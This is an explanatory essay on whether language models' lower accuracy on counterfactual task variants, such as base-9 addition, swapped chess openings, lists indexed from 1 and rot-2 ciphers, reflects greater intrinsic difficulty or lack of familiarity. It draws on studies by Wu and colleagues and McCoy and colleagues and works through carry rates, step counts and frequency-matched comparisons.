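# Are counterfactual tasks harder or only less familiar? Difficulty and human baselines in tests of language models

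## Default tasks, counterfactual variants and the question of difficulty

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Such programs can also add numbers, work out what a piece of code prints and judge chess moves, and researchers use such tasks to test how well they reason. A high score has at least two possible explanations. The model may follow a general procedure, such as adding column by column and carrying, or it may reproduce patterns tied to the version of the task most common in its training text.

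One way to tell whether a model has learned a general method or memorized the usual task is to change a rule and test again. For example, addition in base 10 becomes addition in base 9, or a chess game starts with the knights and bishops swapped. The usual version is the default condition, the changed version is a counterfactual variant, and the accuracy lost between them is the default-counterfactual gap. Many readers take a large gap as a sign that the model memorized the default, which assumes that the changed task is no harder in itself. The difficulty confound is the possibility that it is harder. If base 9 takes more work than base 10, a solver with a fully general method that sometimes makes mistakes would also show a gap.

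### How the method works

The best-known version of the test comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* by Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) at MIT and Boston University. They treat a task as a function $f_w$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $y$ under a set of conditions $w$, which they call a world model. For addition, $x$ is a pair of numbers and $w$ includes the number base. The default world is the set of conditions that apply in most instances of the task in written text. A counterfactual world changes one of those conditions but keeps the general procedure the same. It only has to be less common than the default, so it can be something that people have long known about and that appears in the training text, such as base 9.

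Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use 27 + 62 as their example in the peer-reviewed version of the paper. In base 10, the answer is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens. The units column gives 7 + 2, which is nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. The next column gives 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so one again writes 0 and carries 1. The answer is 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this, since 27 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56, and 25 + 56 = 81, which is 9 × 9 and therefore 100 in base 9.

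In both bases, you add each column and carry when the sum reaches the base. But adding these two numbers takes two carries in base 9 and none in base 10, so even in this example the two versions are not obviously equal in difficulty.

The study has eleven tasks. One is two-digit addition, and two others are running and writing Python programs when list indexing starts at 1 instead of 0. Two tasks test language and logic: finding the subject and verb in English with a changed word order, and drawing logical conclusions from false premises. Two are spatial: placing objects on a map with altered compass directions, and drawing objects upside down or sideways. The music tasks are fingering chords on a retuned guitar or ukulele and naming a note of a well-known melody in another key. The last two tasks are judging chess openings and playing the card game SET with one rule inverted.

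A model could fail any of these variants simply because it ignored the sentence stating the new rule. Each variant therefore comes with a comprehension check, a much simpler question whose answer differs between the default and counterfactual versions. For number bases, the check asks which number comes next, so in base 9 a model should answer that 10 follows 8. For chess, it asks on which squares the knights and bishops start. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed these checks by intuition. Passing one shows that the model has registered the rule, but not that the task is then easy. A schoolchild can know that 10 follows 8 in base 9 and still struggle with a page of base-9 sums.

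### What GPT-4 scored in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and PaLM-2 from Google. They asked each question once plainly and once with the added phrase "Let's think step by step", which prompts the model to write out a chain of thought before its answer. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 two-digit sums in each base, and on 200 comprehension questions.

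| Base | Sums, plain prompt | Sums, step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 (default) | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

These results are for a model from March 2023 and don't show what current systems can do. The gap also depends on the prompt. In base 8 it is about 18 points with the plain prompt and 38 points with step-by-step working, although the sums require the same arithmetic. The gap therefore can't be a direct measure of how hard base 8 is. The model also did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, which the paper attributes to 8 and 16 being more common in text.

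Outside base 10, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer. This guards against credit for reciting, since a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would score zero. GPT-4 scored well above zero everywhere. (The same filter has a side effect on difficulty: in bases 8 and 9, only a carry can make the two answers differ.)

In the chess task, the model classifies a four-move opening as legal or illegal. Half the openings are legal only from the normal starting position, and half only with knights and bishops swapped, so random guessing scores 50%. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 classified 87.8% of openings correctly for normal chess and 53.6% for the swapped board. With the plain prompt, it scored 73.8% and 50.0%. GPT-4 passed the comprehension check every time.

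GPT-4 scored near chance on the swapped-board questions, so it was neither reciting the answers for ordinary chess nor working out the new ones. If it had judged every opening by the normal rules with its usual accuracy, it would have got most of these questions wrong and scored about 12%.

The size of the gap varies widely across the other tasks. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 fell from 98.8% to 82.7% on logic and from 73.5% to 24.8% on predicting what Python programs print. Performance on most variants stayed above chance, so Wu and colleagues do not claim that the models only memorize. They describe reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. The news site The Decoder was less careful, running a headline that models like GPT-4 "memorize more than they reason".

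### The inference and the premise it needs

Put as an argument, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model scores much higher on the default than on the counterfactual variant.
2. It has understood the changed rule.
3. The two versions are similarly hard.
4. A solver with a general procedure would score about the same on two versions that it understands and that are similarly hard.
5. So part of the model's success on the default comes from something that works only for the default.

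Wu and colleagues measured premise 1. The comprehension check supports premise 2 firmly for GPT-4, but much less so for the weaker models (Claude got 47.5% of the base-9 check questions right, and GPT-3.5 got 56.0% in base 11). Premise 4 is close to a definition of a general procedure. Premise 3 is a condition that Wu and colleagues set themselves. They write that they can attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning a fit to familiar cases that does not carry over to others, *if* they keep the task "similarly hard" in the two worlds. They chose the bases partly with this in mind, and they chose lists that count from 1 because real languages such as MATLAB and R work that way. They report no measurement of whether the tasks were in fact similarly hard.

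The argument fails without premise 3. Suppose a solver has memorized nothing and uses one general method that gets each step right 95% of the time. It will score about 81% on a four-step task and about 66% on a variant that takes eight steps, a gap of 15 points.

The same arithmetic also limits the objection. Working step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. If every step carried the same risk of error, the base-9 sums would need about 52 times as many steps to produce that fall (ln 0.386 / ln 0.982 ≈ 52). That is implausible, so extra length alone can't plausibly explain the result. GPT-4 must have got individual steps wrong far more often in base 9, either because they are harder in some way that a count of steps misses, or because it had much less practice at them.

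The melody task is another matter, and it is the one where Wu and colleagues worry most about their own premise. They asked for the *n*-th note of a tune such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", in C major as the default and in other keys as the variant. A solver that stores a tune as a pattern of intervals can read it off in any key with equal ease. But many musicians recall the note in the familiar key and then shift it, which makes two steps out of one. GPT-4 fell from 64.3% to 44.9% here. On the equal-risk assumption, and ignoring lucky guesses, that takes only 1.8 times as many steps. A solver that retrieved first and transposed second would show roughly this gap. (The default condition had only 56 questions, so the match should not carry much weight.)

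They answer that the model could have used either strategy, so using the longer one may itself be a sign of overfitting to the familiar key. This is a reasonable point, but it changes the claim. On this account, the gap arises because the variant took more work, and it took more work because the solver knew the default better, so difficulty and familiarity are no longer rival explanations.

Wu and colleagues concede that making the default and counterfactual versions of a task equally difficult is not always possible, and that "an objective difficulty measure may not even exist". They give their own choice of bases as an example, since base 11 has one more digit than base 10 and sums in base 9 are longer on average. How much this matters for two-digit numbers is debatable. The paper includes this concession among its limitations, but its conclusion attributes the performance gap between the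 two versions to overfitting without repeating it.

One piece of their evidence does seem independent of premise 3. When they lengthened the numbers from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, but from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They attribute the gentler decline in base 10 to memorization, since length should matter little to someone who already knows the answers. But a high error rate in base 9 would produce the same contrast without memorization. If each column carries a fixed risk of error, doubling the number of columns squares the accuracy, and 0.386 squared is 0.149, close to the result for base 9. By the same rule, base 10 should have dropped only to about 96%, so it declined more than predicted. Accuracy in the other bases fell faster still (from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16), so the rule is too crude to rely on much, but it does show that a steep decline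 alone cannot distinguish memorization from difficulty.

Later work sometimes infers recitation from a drop in accuracy without requiring the tasks to be equally hard. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a study of models trained by reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers), tests whether models recite knowledge instead of reasoning from a new premise. Its formal criterion counts the hypothesis as confirmed if accuracy on the counterfactual set is far below accuracy on a balanced set, whether or not the two sets are equally hard. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion, and the study concludes that the models favor recitation over reasoning. The study also cites the models' written reasoning as support, which is the right kind of evidence, but its main test relies only on the drop in accuracy.

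Researchers still use the contrast between bases. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, on addition and multiplication in bases 7 and 10. They studied how much repeated attempts help, so they did not need to assume that the two bases are equally hard.

### Would people do worse too?

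If premise 3 is in doubt, an obvious test is to give both versions to people. Wu and colleagues themselves allow that people may do worse on the variants when their time is fixed, but not necessarily when they have ample time to reason and revise. They draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a solver can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does under given limits of time, memory and instruction. They hypothesize that people have the competence to handle new task conditions, even if they sometimes need time to turn it into reliable performance.

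They tested no people on the paired tasks. They cite cognitive science research on how people simulate alternative outcomes, but this is evidence of general flexibility and tells us little about base-9 sums. MIT's own article, *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* (2024), also reports no human results and says only that human players "are expected" to be able to judge the altered chess positions, given enough time. Early readers noticed the gap. One asked for a comparison in which people complete both versions, and wondered how far grade-school students' scores would drop if they had to work in base 9.

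The hypothesis may well be right. Anyone who followed the sum above has the competence in question. But following one sum doesn't show how many of 1,000 such sums the same person would get right, or how long they would take.

Fairness is also a problem, because if a person's slips under time pressure count as mere performance errors, a model's slips under one short prompt might too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) discusses an earlier study that found people better than models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no context at all. The models therefore faced a heavier auxiliary task demand, which is work that a test requires but that is not the ability under test. Wu and colleagues partly concede the point in a footnote, calling it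 arguable whether their set-up gave the models enough room to work. They add that worked examples in the prompt, which give more room, shrank the gap without closing it.

They conclude that human behaviour is largely irrelevant, because imitating people need not be the goal of a language model. This is reasonable as a statement of aims, since a calculator that failed in base 9 would be a bad calculator however people fared. But human results are still useful here because they show how a second solver does on the same items. If people also lose accuracy on the variant, the assumption of equal difficulty looks weaker, though it would not be refuted, since people have spent their lives in base 10 as well.

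### Three meanings of "harder"

That last complication shows that "the variant is harder" can be three different claims.

Calling a variant "harder" can mean that it takes more steps. The number of steps depends on the procedure used, which therefore has to be stated, but not on what the solver has practised. For example, adding two numbers directly in base 9 takes far fewer steps than converting them to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. Here, "intrinsic difficulty" means the number of steps a task takes under a stated procedure, which can be counted with pencil and paper.

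Difficulty can also mean that this particular solver has had less practice. If a society counted in nines and filled its libraries with base-9 sums, the number of steps in each base would be the same as now, but a model trained on those libraries would presumably do worse in base 10. For a language model, the nearest thing to practice is task frequency, which is how often a version of the task appears in its training text. Wu and colleagues had no access to the four models' training data, so their remarks about which bases are common rest on general knowledge rather than counts.

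"Harder" can also mean only that measured accuracy is lower. In this sense, a counterfactual variant is harder by definition whenever models score lower on it than on the default task. Saying that accuracy fell because the variant is harder then repeats the result without explaining it, so it is not an objection to the memorization reading.

The dispute over *Reasoning or Reciting?* is about how much of models' lower accuracy on counterfactual tasks comes from extra steps and how much from lack of practice, and different evidence bears on each. Counting the steps in a written-out procedure measures the work involved, not the effect of practice. Comparing two variants that need the same steps, one common in text and one rare, isolates the effect of practice. Training a model that has no familiar default removes the difference in practice, so any remaining gap must come from the task. Tests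 on people measure the accuracy of a different kind of solver, one with its own long practice in the default. Benchmark makers who check that original and rewritten problems are equally difficult often rely on measured accuracy too, in which case the check is only as reliable as the solvers they tested.

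## Counting the steps that each variant requires

Two-digit addition is the easiest variant to measure on paper because the procedure is the same in every base. Simple algebra is enough to calculate the size of the two effects that Wu and colleagues concede: the extra digit in base 11 and the longer sums in base 9.

### Carries, digits and addition facts

Draw two two-digit numbers at random in base $b$, with every two-digit number equally likely. Each units digit can then be anything from 0 to $b-1$, which makes $b^2$ possible pairs. If one digit is $x$, exactly $x$ values of the other bring the column up to $b$ or more. Adding these up over all $x$ gives $0 + 1 + \dots + (b-1) = b(b-1)/2$ pairs that carry, so the chance of a carry from the units column is

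$$\frac{b(b-1)/2}{b^2} = \frac{b-1}{2b}.$$

The answer has three digits if the sum reaches $b^2$. Two-digit numbers run from $b$ to $b^2-1$, so there are $b(b-1)$ of them. Write the two numbers as $b+i$ and $b+j$. Their sum stays below $b^2$ when $i+j$ is less than $b(b-2)$, which happens for $b(b-2)(b-1)^2/2$ pairs. Dividing by the total number of pairs, $b^2(b-1)^2$, gives a chance of $(b-2)/(2b)$ for a two-digit answer. The chance of a three-digit answer is therefore

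$$1 - \frac{b-2}{2b} = \frac{b+2}{2b}.$$

The solver also needs a table of single-digit sums. If 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 count as one fact, the table has $b(b+1)/2$ entries.

| Base | Carry from the units column | Three-digit sum | Addition facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43.8% | 62.5% | 36 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 61.1% | 45 |
| 10 | 45.0% | 60.0% | 55 |
| 11 | 45.5% | 59.1% | 66 |
| 16 | 46.9% | 56.3% | 136 |

Adding two two-digit numbers gives a three-digit answer slightly more often in base 9 than in base 10, by about 11 in every thousand sums. Each of these answers requires a carry from the tens column, but carries from the units column are slightly rarer in base 9, which offsets half of the difference. The average sum in base $b$ has $1 + 1/(2b)$ carries, which is 1.056 in base 9 and 1.050 in base 10.

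GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 9 or 11, though base 16 would be by far the hardest if difficulty depended on the size of the addition table. By that measure, base 9 would be easier than base 10, because it has ten fewer facts, and base 11 would be harder, because it has 11 more. A solver who knows the decimal table also doesn't have to learn a whole new one. In base 9, 25 of the 45 facts have the same written answer as in base 10, because the sum is below nine. The other 20 answers are the decimal answer plus one, so 8 + 7 is 15 in base 10 and 16 in base 9.

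These calculations assume that every pair of numbers is equally likely to appear in the test. But Wu and colleagues filtered out sums whose answers have the same digits as in decimal addition, which removed every carry-free sum in bases 8 and 9. The units column produces no carry with probability $(b+1)/(2b)$. The tens digits start at 1, so the tens column then produces none with probability $(b-2)/(2(b-1))$. Without the filter, 24.3% of sums in base 9 and 24.1% in base 8 would therefore be carry-free.

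With those sums gone, three-digit answers make up 80.7% of the expected base-9 sample and 82.4% of the base-8 sample, compared with 60% in base 10, which had no filter. The average base-9 sum now has 1.39 carries instead of 1.06. In base 11 the filter removes about 16% of sums, and 71% of the rest have three-digit answers. In base 16 it removes about 3%, and the share is 58%. The choice of test items therefore added far more work than the base did.

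The filter accounts for at most 15 points of the gap of about 60 between base 9 and base 10. If GPT-4 would have got every discarded base-9 sum right, its accuracy with step-by-step prompting on an unfiltered sample would have been 0.243 + 0.757 × 0.386, or about 53.5%, still some 45 points below its score in base 10. The filter also can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in base 8 than in base 9, because the filtered samples in those two bases are almost identical in carries and length.

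The choice of operands also affects the carry rate in Liu and colleagues' comparison of bases 7 and 10. They draw the operands of one-digit base-7 sums from 1 to 6, so 21 of the 36 possible pairs (58%) carry. If they included zero, 21 of 49 pairs (43%) would carry. Leaving out zero changes the carry rate more than any change of base in the table does.

### Converting to base 10 and back

These counts assume that the solver adds directly in the new base, but it could instead convert to base 10 and back. For 27 + 62 in base 9, it would convert 27 to 25 and 62 to 56, add them to get 81, and convert 81 back to 100. This takes four steps, while the default task in base 10 needs only the addition.

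If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the whole calculation succeeds with probability $p^4$. For accuracy to fall to 20%, $p$ has to be about 0.67, since $0.67^4 \approx 0.20$. A solver that gets each step right two times in three will get only one sum in five right. (Independence matters here. If the mistakes cluster on the same difficult sums, accuracy will be higher than $p^4$.)

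GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 would correspond to a $p$ of about 0.79. But one of the four steps is addition in base 10, which GPT-4 did correctly 98.2% of the time with two-digit numbers. If all four steps had been that reliable, its accuracy in base 9 would have been $0.982^4$, or about 93%. To bring accuracy down to 38.6%, each of the three conversions would have to succeed only about 73% of the time. So the detour can explain the gap only if GPT-4 was bad at converting between bases.

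A conversion takes more work than the word "step" suggests. Converting 62 from base 9 takes a multiplication and an addition (6 × 9 + 2), and converting 81 back to base 9 takes two divisions with remainder. The sum then has seven steps rather than four, and the reliability needed for 38.6% accuracy rises to 0.87 per step. The count depends on how finely one divides the procedure as well as on the procedure itself.

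An intermediate method is to add each column in base 10 and correct the result whenever it reaches nine, which takes one extra step per carry. The same base-9 sum therefore takes no extra steps, one or two, or at least three, depending on the method.

The clearest evidence of which procedure models use comes from a related task. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then maps 14 to February, rather than counting round the circle in which it internally arranges the months.

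The researchers established this by intervening in the model's calculation. They copied the part of its internal state that holds the result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem, and the model then tended to output 14. The model gave the correct sum in 63% of these interventions, even for questions that it had originally answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October. In many of its mistakes, the addition was right and the conversion back to a month went wrong. This result from one small model on a calendar task doesn't show what GPT-4 did with base 9, but it does show that models sometimes work through base 10 and that the steps involved can differ in reliability.

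Training may influence which method a model uses when it writes out its reasoning. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training examples show one way of proceeding without any reason for choosing it. In a path-finding task, models trained on such examples became highly confident at each fork, including when they took the wrong branch. If the same happens with methods of calculation, the number of steps a model takes on a base-9 sum depends partly on which worked solutions its developers trained it on.

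### Is a detour a sign of memorization?

For melodies, Wu and colleagues replied that taking the longer route may be a sign of overfitting to the default. The same argument applies to number bases, since adding in base 10 is convenient only because the solver has practiced it so much.

This argument is right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than memorization. A solver that had only memorized decimal sums couldn't convert 62 from base 9, because that requires knowing that the 6 stands for six nines. Reusing one reliable method of addition for months, weekdays and hours, as Llama-3.1-8B does, is also a sensible way to generalize. A model that converts and then makes an error has a general understanding of place value but also one component that works well only in base 10.

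In the melody task, the number of steps depends on how the solver stores the tune. "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in C major begins C C G G A A G. A solver might store this as positions in the scale, 1 1 5 5 6 6 5. To name the third note in D major, it recalls 5 and looks up the fifth note of the D major scale, which is A. In C major it recalls 5 and looks up G, so both keys take two steps. A solver that stores note names can recall G in one step in C major, but in D major it also has to move G up a tone, so the new key is harder only for this solver.

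In the comprehension check for this task, the model has to name the *n*-th note of the scale in the new key. This is also the second step for a solver that stores positions. The check therefore measures how reliably the model performs one step of a possible procedure, as well as whether it has registered the rule.

The choice of keys adds some difficulty unrelated to how a solver stores the tune. Six of the 20 altered keys (B♯, D♯, E♯, G♯, A♯ and F♭ major) need double sharps or double flats, and musicians rarely write in them. Their scales take more care to spell than G major, so an average over all 20 keys mixes easy transpositions with harder ones.

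### Testing the stages separately

Testing each step separately is a direct way to find the weak one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, using 11 datasets, including 6,000 items of base arithmetic from Wu and colleagues. They split each task into four stages: identifying the relevant variables, drawing a graph of which variable affects which, identifying what has changed, and working out the consequences. At each stage they gave the model the correct results of the earlier ones, so that an early mistake couldn't lower the later scores.

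On base arithmetic, GPT-5 had an F1 score of 87.8 out of 100 for the intermediate quantity under the changed condition and 82.7 for the final outcome. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the seven models, scored 59.1 and 52.4. All seven did worse on the outcome than on the intermediate quantity, even though they were given the correct causal structure. F1 combines the share of expected items that a model found with the share of its answers that were right, so a score of 82.7 doesn't mean that GPT-5 got 17% of its sums wrong.

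The four stages come from the theory of causal inference and don't correspond to converting, adding and converting back. The outcome scores also cover only the changed condition, so they don't measure the gap between default and counterfactual performance. But the technique would transfer easily to base-9 addition. One could ask a model, in separate questions, to convert 62 from base 9 to base 10, to add 25 and 56, and to convert 81 to base 9. If the product of the success rates on these steps matched the model's accuracy on whole sums, the detour through base 10 would explain its errors well. If accuracy on whole sums were much lower, the model would be failing in some other way, perhaps by slipping back into decimal addition halfway through.

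### Swapped chess pieces and lists that count from 1

Chess with the knights and bishops swapped keeps all the rules of movement. In both versions, a solver judges a move by finding the piece, applying its rule, and checking that the path and the destination are free. White has 20 possible first moves in each version, 16 with pawns and four with knights. The counts can differ after that. In ordinary chess, moving the king's pawn two squares opens a path for a bishop, but on the swapped board the bishops start next to the rooks and stay blocked behind other pawns. If White opens with this move and Black moves its own king's pawn one square, White then has 30 legal moves in ordinary chess and 25 on the swapped board.

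The swapped version takes no more steps and has slightly fewer moves to consider. However, the solver must keep overriding its habit of placing a knight on g1. This is extra work only for a solver with that habit, so it doesn't count towards intrinsic difficulty. The number of steps doesn't explain GPT-4's near-chance score on these openings.

For lists that count from 1, the direct procedure is equally short. The expression `"qrstu"[4]` gives the fifth letter, u, in Python and the fourth, t, in the altered language. A solver might instead subtract 1 from every index and then proceed as in Python, which adds a step each time. Wu and colleagues point out that this shortcut fails for dictionaries, which are indexed by key and aren't affected by the change. Negative indices also keep their old meaning, while the built-in functions `range` and `enumerate` start from 1 by default. Experience with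 R or MATLAB helps only partly, because a slice in those languages includes its upper limit, unlike a slice in the altered language.

The work can also differ from item to item. One of their example programs adds up the even numbers at positions 1, 3 and 5 of a list. Given the list 4, 5, 6, 7, 2, 122, Python selects 5, 7 and 122, of which only 122 is even. The altered language selects 4, 6 and 2, which are all even and sum to 12. Both versions look up three entries, but only the altered one has to add numbers together. With some other lists, the Python version would require more addition.

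A small loss of reliability per step can compound over a long program, even when both versions have the same number of steps. On the comprehension check, a set of very simple list operations, GPT-4 scored 99.7% for Python and 90.9% for the altered language with step-by-step prompting. If each list operation in a full program carried the same relative loss, about 12 operations would be enough to produce the entire fall on full programs, from 73.5% to 24.8%. Programs that loop over lists can easily contain that many. Length widens the gap here but does not cause it, since both versions are equally long and the loss per operation already appears in the simplest questions.

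### Difficulty as length of description

The number of steps depends on the procedure, so a measure that depends only on the task, and not on what a solver has seen, would be useful. One candidate is description length, the number of bits needed to write down the rule. Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, applies it to sequences of whole numbers from a large public encyclopedia, which researchers often use to test mathematical reasoning.

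His method compares two ways of recording a sequence. One lists every term. The other states a rule that computes each term from earlier ones, together with the starting terms. For the Fibonacci numbers, in which each term is the sum of the two before it, the rule takes 22 bits, while listing the first 34 terms takes 759. The measure of difficulty is the number of terms a learner must see before a rule becomes cheaper than the list. If the rule uses $r$ earlier terms, with multipliers given by polynomials of degree $d$, and the learner requires $s$ spare terms as a safeguard against coincidence, the predicted number is

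$$n = (r+1)(d+1) + s + r.$$

For Fibonacci, $r = 2$, $d = 0$ and $s = 2$, which gives 7. The formula was exact for 41 of the 46 classical sequences that have such a rule, and within one term for the rest. Making the Fibonacci numbers up to a trillion times larger did not change the answer. How well known a sequence is also has no effect, because the calculation uses only the terms.

Ganeshan then gave 60 sequences to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Some had a stable rule, some had an early rule that a more complex one later replaced, and some fitted a rule at first but had none in the end. Each model saw 20 terms and had to continue the sequence, give a formula or decline to, rate its confidence, and report whether it recognized the sequence. The models declined to give a formula in 65% to 95% of the cases where no rule existed, although Ganeshan had predicted that they would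 be confidently wrong there. All three made confident errors more often on sequences with a stable rule (18%, 45% and 65%) than on those with no rule (12%, 5% and 21%).

He attributes this to memorization, and Llama's correct answers seem to support him. On the sequences with a stable rule, Llama correctly continued five of the six it recognized and none of the other 14. But retrieval can't explain its 13 confident errors on these sequences. At least 12 of them came on sequences it said it didn't recognize, since it got only one recognized sequence wrong. GPT-4o did no better on sequences it recognized (four of 11 correct) than on the rest (four of nine). With about 20 sequences of each kind, 12 failed calls out of 180, and recognition measured only by the models' own reports, the evidence for memorization is thin outside Llama.

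Ganeshan's measure has a more basic limitation for counterfactual tasks, because it captures how hard it is to discover a rule from examples, whereas Wu and colleagues state the rule and ask the model to carry it out. A short rule can be laborious to apply. The code that Ganeshan uses for whole numbers takes 7 bits to write 8, 9, 10 or 11 as the base, and 9 bits to write 16. Base-9 and base-10 addition would therefore be equally difficult, but this measure doesn't account for carries or conversions.

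Description length also depends on what the describer can assume. Ganeshan notes that some of his secondary results change with the choice of code. In a language that already contains decimal addition, base 9 needs a description but base 10 doesn't. Wu and colleagues' prompt for the indexing task similarly defines the new language as Python 3.7 with a list of exceptions.

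## Tests on models with variants matched for difficulty

Researchers don't need to measure difficulty exactly if the rare version of a task plainly takes no more work than the common one. If a model still does much worse on the rare version, extra work can't be the reason, and lack of practice is the most obvious explanation. This design requires no human data, but it does require a good argument that the rare version is no harder and an estimate of how often each version appears in text.

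McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, built a set of such pairs. They started from the way language models learn. A model that learns by predicting the next word meets many examples of common tasks and few of rare ones, so they predicted that it would do worse on rare tasks even when the two are equally complex. Wu and colleagues had relied on general knowledge about which conditions are common. McCoy and colleagues counted, mostly in C4, a large public collection of web text. (C4 is a stand-in, since OpenAI has not published the training data of the two models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

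### Common and rare versions of five tasks

One task is decoding a shift cipher, a code that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13 moves letters thirteen places, and people use it online to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Rot-2 moves them two places and is about 60 times rarer. Another is applying a linear function. The common version converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special meaning. A third task uses Pig Latin, which turns "main" into "ainmay". McCoy and colleagues invented a variant called Boar Etruscan, which turns "main" into "ainmuv". The remaining tasks are forming acronyms and sorting words.

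They used plain prompts, without asking for step-by-step working. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows.

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | rot-13 | 51% | rot-2 | 2% |
| Applying a function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Translating from English | Pig Latin | 39% | Boar Etruscan | 13% |
| Forming an acronym | first letters | 76% | second letters | 3% |
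| Sorting words | alphabetical | 80% | reverse alphabetical | 32% |

The two linear functions are one of the better-matched pairs, since each takes one multiplication, one division and one addition, and the rare one uses slightly smaller numbers. The gap remained when McCoy and colleagues chose inputs that gave both functions the same answers. GPT-4 then scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one, and GPT-3.5 scored 60% and 1%. Some of this advantage may come from reciting memorized pairs of numbers without doing any arithmetic, because text for international readers often gives a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit.

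Pig Latin allows a finer comparison, because its speakers disagree about words that begin with a vowel. "And" becomes "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay", depending on the variant. McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 cases of these variants, respectively, in the Pile, another public collection of text. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the variant's frequency, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common. It did best with the most common variant even though that variant has slightly more to remember than the second most common, which uses "ay" for all words. The most common uses "way" for words that begin with a vowel and "ay" for the rest.

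The acronym pair is a weaker match. To reach the second letter of a word, a solver may have to pass the first, which would double the number of letters to deal with. But if every step carried the same risk of error, doubling the steps would lower GPT-4's accuracy from 76% to about 58%, and a fall to 3% would take about 13 times as many steps. Language models also read text in chunks that are often whole words, so they have to know how a word is spelled to find its second letter, but GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

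Sorting is the pair for which an extra step could explain most of the gap. To put words in reverse alphabetical order, a solver might sort them alphabetically and then reverse the list. In a separate task, GPT-4 reversed sequences of words correctly 53% of the time when the result was improbable as text, as a sorted list usually is. Given its 80% accuracy on alphabetical sorting, sorting and then reversing would succeed roughly 42% of the time (0.80 × 0.53), not far above the 32% it scored on reverse sorting.

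As a control, McCoy and colleagues asked the models to sort lists of numbers in ascending and descending order. These two orders are mentioned about equally often in C4 (21,562 and 31,378 times), unlike alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order (95,942 and 629 times). GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending and 80% on descending order, and GPT-3.5 scored 66% and 58%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Reversing an order therefore does not in itself make sorting harder. If GPT-4 did take an extra step to sort words in reverse, it was probably because it had learned the alphabet in one direction.

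A few other comparisons showed no clear gap. When GPT-3.5 encoded messages instead of decoding them, it scored near zero with both rot-13 and rot-2, too low to show a difference. Neither model's accuracy varied reliably between the variants of Pig Latin when it translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) added three models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, the journal version of the study. One of them, Llama 3, did slightly better on the Fahrenheit function than on the rare one, but the difference was not significant.

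### Why rot-2 is the telling case

GPT-4 decoded about half of the rot-13 messages and one in fifty of the rot-2 messages. The work of counting can't explain this gap, because a solver who counts moves back thirteen places per letter for rot-13 and two for rot-2, which should make rot-2 much easier. An explanation based on difficulty would have to show that rot-2 is harder in some other way.

Rot-13 and rot-2 are not perfectly matched for difficulty, because rot-13, the more common cipher, is easier in two ways. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving thirteen places forward leads to the same letter as moving thirteen places back, and a solver who goes in the wrong direction still gets the right answer. With rot-2, the same mistake makes every letter wrong by four places. Rot-13 is also easier to memorize, because it consists of thirteen swaps (a with n, b with o and so on), while rot-2 has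 26 separate substitutions.

Rot-13 is its own inverse, so a model can't decode it in the wrong direction, but this advantage is too small to explain GPT-4's much lower score on rot-2. If GPT-4 decoded rot-2 as reliably as rot-13 whenever it went in the right direction, it would have had to go in the wrong direction in 96% of the messages to score 2%. Results on rot-1 and rot-3 rule the explanation out more directly, because neither cipher is its own inverse and GPT-4 still decoded 82% of rot-1 messages and 76% of rot-3 messages. Both are common in text, rot-1 because it is the simplest example of a shift and rot-3 because Julius Caesar used it. Rot-2 has the same structure and needs more steps than rot-1 but fewer than rot-3, so it's hard to think of any measure of difficulty that would make it much harder than both. McCoy and colleagues tested all 25 possible shifts, and GPT-4 scored below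 3% on every one except rot-1, rot-3 and rot-13.

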